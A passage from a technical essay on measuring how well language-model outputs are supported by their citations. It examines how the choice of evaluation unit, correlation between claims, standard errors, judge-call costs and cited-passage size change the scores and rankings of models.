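| Exclude s1 and s6 from the denominator | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Credit each citation to the claim sentences before it | 3 of 4 | 75% |
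| Split s3 and s5 into two claims each | 5 of 6 | 83% |

Merging the four claim sentences into two blocks lowers the score from 3 of 4 to 1 of 2, because s2 is now in the same block as s3 and fails with it.

The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Averaged over all six orders, crediting citations backwards accounts for about 35 of the 67 points, and the other two changes account for about 16 each. Crediting backwards has such a large effect because half the claim sentences in the bridge answer come before their citation.

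The denominator alone can change a ranking. In *Verifiable by Construction*, matching quotes fully supported 24.9% of claude-haiku-4.5's claim sentences and 13.2% of gpt-4.1-mini's. As a share of all sentences, the figures are 10.9% and 12.0%, which puts gpt-4.1-mini ahead. The filter that selects claim sentences had removed more than half of claude-haiku-4.5's sentences.

### Why larger units pass less often

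As with blocks under pass-or-fail grading, any unit passes less often when it contains more claims. If each claim has a probability $p$ of being supported, independently of the others, a unit with $m$ claims passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^m.$$

The table gives the pass rate for two systems, one with 90% of its claims supported and one with 95%.

| Claims in the unit | $p$ = 0.90 | $p$ = 0.95 | Gap |
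|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

A system with 90% of its claims supported can therefore score 53%, and a 5-point lead can look like a 20-point one. Real text seems to follow the same general pattern. In the clinical study, claude-opus-5's rate of full support fell from 59.3% for claim sentences under 25 words to 28.1% for those of 35 words or more.

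Judging small units doesn't avoid this effect if the evaluator then combines the verdicts strictly. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating chatbots, judges claims one at a time but marks the whole response inaccurate if any claim lacks support, so longer responses fail more often.

The rule for combining verdicts can change which unit appears better. Iqbal and colleagues compared snippets with single claims in 14 settings under several rules. Snippets did better in 7 settings when one false unit was enough to make an answer false, and in 12 when it took two. When every unit had to be false, single claims did slightly better on MedHallu. Such a strict rule favors whichever method produces more units, because a larger set of units is less likely to be entirely false.

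### Correlated errors, half credit and weights

Claims in the same block often rest on the same page, so if the system picked the wrong page, they may all fail. Large units therefore pass with a probability higher than $p^m$. If the claims in a block always share the same verdict, the block passes with probability $p$ however many claims it has.

A simple model covers the cases in between. In a share $\rho$ of the blocks, all the claims share one verdict, and in the rest they are independent. The correlation between any two claims in a block is then $\rho$, and a block passes with probability

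$$\rho p + (1-\rho)p^m.$$

The table compares this with giving half credit to blocks that mix supported and unsupported claims, using $p$ = 0.90. The half-credit column again assumes independent claims.

| Claims in the unit | Independent | Correlation of 0.2 | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

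A modest correlation makes little difference to small units. Half credit makes a bigger difference. It removes the effect of unit size for units of two claims but only reduces it for longer units.

Giving half credit for partial support can also reverse a ranking. In *Verifiable by Construction*, 44.1% of claude-haiku-4.5's claims with matching quotes had full support, compared with 37.8% of claude-opus-5's. Nearly all the rest of claude-opus-5's matched claims had partial support, while many of claude-haiku-4.5's had none. With half credit, claude-opus-5 would score higher, at 68.8% to claude-haiku-4.5's 63.6%.

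Weighting blocks by their number of claims stops a block of one claim from counting as much as a block of five, but it widens the gap between the block score and the claim score. Suppose a report has ten blocks with one claim each and ten with five, and each claim has a 90% chance of support. The expected claim score is then 90%, and the expected plain average of the block verdicts is 75%. Weighting lowers that average to 64%, because the long blocks fail more often and now count for more.

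To get back to 90%, the evaluator also has to credit each block for the share of its claims that are supported, which requires judging each claim. *TriQua*, Liu and colleagues' method, does something similar by scoring a fact's core and qualifiers separately.

Length is also a poor guide to importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) borrows the idea of vital information from nugget-based evaluation and weights each claim by how much it matters to the user. These weights reflect readers' needs better than word counts do, but assigning them adds another judgment that evaluators can dispute.

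### Standard errors for an invented report

A score based on fewer units is usually noisier. Suppose a report has 60 claims in 40 sentences, grouped into 20 blocks. Each block has one sentence that makes one claim and one that makes two. Each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a score $\bar{s}$ based on $n$ independent pass-or-fail verdicts:

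$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}.$$

| Unit | Number of units | Expected score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 60 | 90.0% | 3.9 points |
| Sentence | 40 | 85.5% | 5.6 points |
| Block | 20 | 72.9% | 9.9 points |

A 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either way, so the block score could easily be off by nearly 20 points.

Blocks are hardly worse than claims at separating two systems, because they increase the gap between the systems' scores about as much as they increase its standard error. Suppose a second system writes a report of the same shape with 95% of its claims supported. The expected gap is 5.0 points with claims, with a standard error of 4.8, and 12.8 points with blocks, with a standard error of 12.6. The gap is about one standard error in both cases, so one report from each system isn't enough to tell the systems apart.

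This holds only for systems that are mostly right. If 50% of one system's claims and 55% of the other's were supported, the gap would be 0.55 standard errors with claims and 0.37 with blocks. Most blocks would fail for both systems, and the block verdicts would not show how many claims in each block were supported.

### When claims fail together

The standard error for claims is too small if claims in a block tend to share a verdict. The usual correction multiplies the variance by a design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

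$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of claims in each block and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. Dividing the number of claims by the factor gives the effective number, meaning how many independent claims would be equally informative.

The table applies this to the invented report, with the simple model above for the block scores.

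| Correlation | Design effect | Effective number of claims | Standard error, claims | Block score | Standard error, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 3.9 points | 72.9% | 9.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 43 | 4.6 points | 76.3% | 9.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 30 | 5.5 points | 81.5% | 8.7 points |
| 1 | 3.0 | 20 | 6.7 points | 90.0% | 6.7 points |

In the last row, the 60 claims contain no more information than the 20 blocks. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit for patients. If everyone at a practice is identical, measuring more than one of them has no advantage.

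The right value of $\rho$ for claims in a block is uncertain. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20, but it studies people in groups. Tests made of related questions are a closer comparison. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. If the groups in each test are treated as equal in size, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09. This variation is a good reason to estimate $\rho$ from the data instead of assuming a value.

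If block sizes vary little, the average size works well enough in the formula, and the maximum gives a cautious estimate. If the invented report's longest block had ten claims, using the maximum would raise the design effect at $\rho$ = 0.2 from 1.4 to 2.8.

An evaluator can avoid choosing $\rho$ by resampling. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole clusters at random instead of single observations, which keeps related verdicts together. But the 20 blocks of one report are too few for this method. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

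### Comparing systems over many questions

Claims in the same answer may fail for the same reasons, even when they are in different blocks. It is therefore safer to average the verdicts within each answer and calculate the standard error across the benchmark's answers. Iqbal and colleagues similarly resample whole answers. An evaluator who extracts 60 claims from each of 100 answers then has 100 observations rather than 6,000, and splitting the answers into smaller units adds less precision than it would if the units were independent.

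When two systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and averaging those differences. Some questions are hard for both systems, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, where the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third. Two systems rarely make the same claims, so the evaluator has to pair answers rather than claims.

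None of these formulas fully accounts for the variation from rerunning the whole evaluation. *Verifiable by Construction* ran each model three times on the same questions. The share of gpt-5.4-mini's claims fully supported by matching quotes was 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%. The simple formula gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for the first run, so three independent draws would typically span about 4 points, but the three runs spanned 8.5. A new run changes the answers, the list of claim sentences and the judge's verdicts, and the simple formula treats the verdicts as independent.

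### Counting the calls

For the invented report, suppose that the judge handles one unit per call and that claim extraction takes one call per sentence.

| Unit | Extraction calls | Judge calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentence | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Claim | 40 | 60 | 100 |

These totals exclude the searches needed to check whether the claims are true, which would add at least 60 steps at one search per claim. The table also omits a filter for sentences that make no claim, because every sentence in the report makes one. Such a filter could add another call per sentence.

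The number of calls depends on batching as well as the unit. *SA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that reproduce research papers, puts up to four claims in one call and requires a separate score for each. Batching this way would reduce the invented report's judge calls from 60 to 15. If the extractor also read the whole report at once, evaluating claims would take 16 calls in total, fewer than evaluating blocks. However, the judge's assessment of one claim may affect its score for the next, and an extractor given a long text may miss more claims.

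*SA-Bench* also uses rules to give 30% to 40% of claims a score of zero without calling a model, for example when a search finds nothing. This saves money, but a true claim gets a zero if the search missed the evidence.

Cost depends on the length of each prompt as well as the number of calls. If the instructions take 300 tokens (words or parts of words), a cited page 2,000 and each claim 20, the judge reads about 47,000 tokens for the blocks, 93,000 for the sentences and 139,000 for the claims. Almost all of these tokens are instructions and pages repeated from call to call, so the cost rises nearly in proportion to the number of calls.

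The length of the unit affects the cost more when the judge sees no source. In *MedSNIP*, grouping cut the number of units by 73% but the cost of judging them by only 54%. In *MiniCheck*, splitting sentences into claims multiplied the cost by two to four.

Larger units are also harder to judge. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, the share of units that mix supported and unsupported claims is zero for single claims, 18% for pairs, 27% for groups of three and 47% for groups of six. Mixed units call for a "partial support" label, on which human judges and GPT-4o agreed only a third of the time in the TREC evaluation. Making fewer calls may therefore make the verdicts less reliable, and some of the money saved may have to be spent on a better judge.

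### How much of the source to cite

Evaluators choose the size of the source passage separately from the unit. They can judge the same claim against one quoted sentence, a paragraph or a whole document, and this choice can change the score more than the choice of unit does.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, claude-opus-5's short quotes fully supported 37.1% of its claims. For the same claims, the share rose to 85.1% when a model searched the guideline sections claude-opus-5 had read to find the missing support. The second figure may be somewhat generous, because one model both found the extra text and decided that it was enough. Changing the writing prompt to ask for a quote that supported every point in the claim, instead of a short one, made quotes about 27% longer and raised full support by 11.3 points on average among claims with matching quotes.

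The choice of source matters as well as the amount. When Amatya and colleagues switched from search results to Wikipedia, both the scores and the ranking of the training methods changed.

### *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, varied passage size while keeping the text the same. They gave two Llama and two GPT-OSS models 585 questions about long documents. Each model saw the whole document, divided into numbered passages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and had to cite passage numbers after each statement. This produced 60,976 statements.

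A citation to a longer passage covers more text, which alone could make it look better. The researchers therefore compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, measured by the total number of cited sentences. One passage of eight sentences counts the same as eight passages of one sentence. The main comparison covered four ranges, from 4–7 sentences to 32–63.

Each statement received a score for precision, the share of its cited passages with relevant information, and for recall, whether all its cited passages together supported it. F1 combines the two. In all 16 combinations of model and range, the best passage size was larger than the smallest available, and in 12 of them it was four or eight sentences. Moving from the smallest size to the best raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed.

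The ranking of the models also changed. The table gives F1 for statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences.

| Model | Passages of 2 sentences | Passages of 16 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.39 | 0.76 |

When passages lengthen from two sentences to 16, GPT-OSS-120B goes from last to first, and Llama-3.1-8B from second to last. The ranking with two-sentence passages is less certain. The scores are averages over four datasets, and GPT-OSS-120B beats Llama-3.1-8B on all four with 16-sentence passages, but loses on three and wins on one with two-sentence passages. There is also little data for the shorter passages, because few statements cite that much text in such small pieces. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, has only 225 such statements, and its F1 of 0.40 has a confidence interval from 0.22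 to 0.61.

### Is it the models or the metric?

Precision favors long passages because a passage counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant. For GPT-OSS-120B, precision rose from 0.31 to 0.85 as passages grew from 2 to 16 sentences. Wang and colleagues argue that recall does not have this bias because the judge reads all the cited text together, and they report that recall usually fell when passages became very long.

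That reply shows that longer passages aren't always better, but not that the shortest ones are worse. In 7 of the 16 combinations, recall was highest with the smallest passages available, so the gain in F1 from larger passages must come from precision. In the other 9, recall also improved at first as passages got longer, which is better evidence that single sentences leave out context the claim needs.

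Even when the amount of cited text is matched, the two groups of statements may still not be comparable, because a model that cites nine separate sentences for one statement may be dealing with a harder claim than a model that cites one eight-sentence passage. The main comparison also leaves out statements that cite exactly one sentence, which are the best case for fine citations.

A second test avoids some of these problems. The researchers chose the best passage size for each dataset using half the questions, then applied it to the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. They didn't match the amount of text cited and still used the lenient measure of precision, but the result shows that a developer can choose a size in advance. The best size depended on the task. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the best size for Llama-3.3-70B was 16 sentences for summaries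 of government reports and four for questions that require combining facts from several documents.

Citations are usually kept short so that people can check them easily, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how easily people can do this. While labeling 200 statements, they often had to read beyond passages of one or two sentences, and with passages of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. Their automatic judge agreed with people about recall on 85.7% of statements with the shortest passages and 78.8% with the longest. Each figure comes from about 70 statements, so the difference could be due to chance.

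### Earlier tests on summaries

Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, used an entailment model to decide whether news articles supported machine-written summaries. They varied how they divided both the articles and the summaries, and tested the model on six datasets with human labels. The table gives the model's average balanced accuracy for different ways of dividing the text.

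| Source text | Summary text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | Whole summary | 72.3% |
| One sentence | One sentence | 75.1% |
| Several best-matching sentences | One sentence | 76.1% |
| Whole article | One sentence | 76.4% |
| One sentence | Part of a sentence | 71.4% |
| Several best-matching sentences | Part of a sentence | 73.3% |

Splitting the summary into sentences worked best, and including more context from the source helped. The "whole article" was at most 500 tokens, so the result doesn't extend to long web pages or reports.

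No combination of units was best on every dataset. On FactCC, matching single sentences scored 89.9% and using the whole article scored 84.6%. On SummEval, the whole article did better, with 84.0% against 79.7%. A small change in the scoring formula mattered more than any of these choices of unit. With both the article and the summary split into single sentences, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.1% when Glover and colleagues used the probability of support alone instead of subtracting the probability of contradiction from it.

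*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) also found that most metrics' average scores rose with more context. It matched each summary sentence with a sentence from the source, then added more and more of the surrounding sentences. As with the citation window in *DeepScholar-Bench*, though, a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. Glover and colleagues did measure accuracy, and found that longer source text made some other entailment models considerably less accurate.
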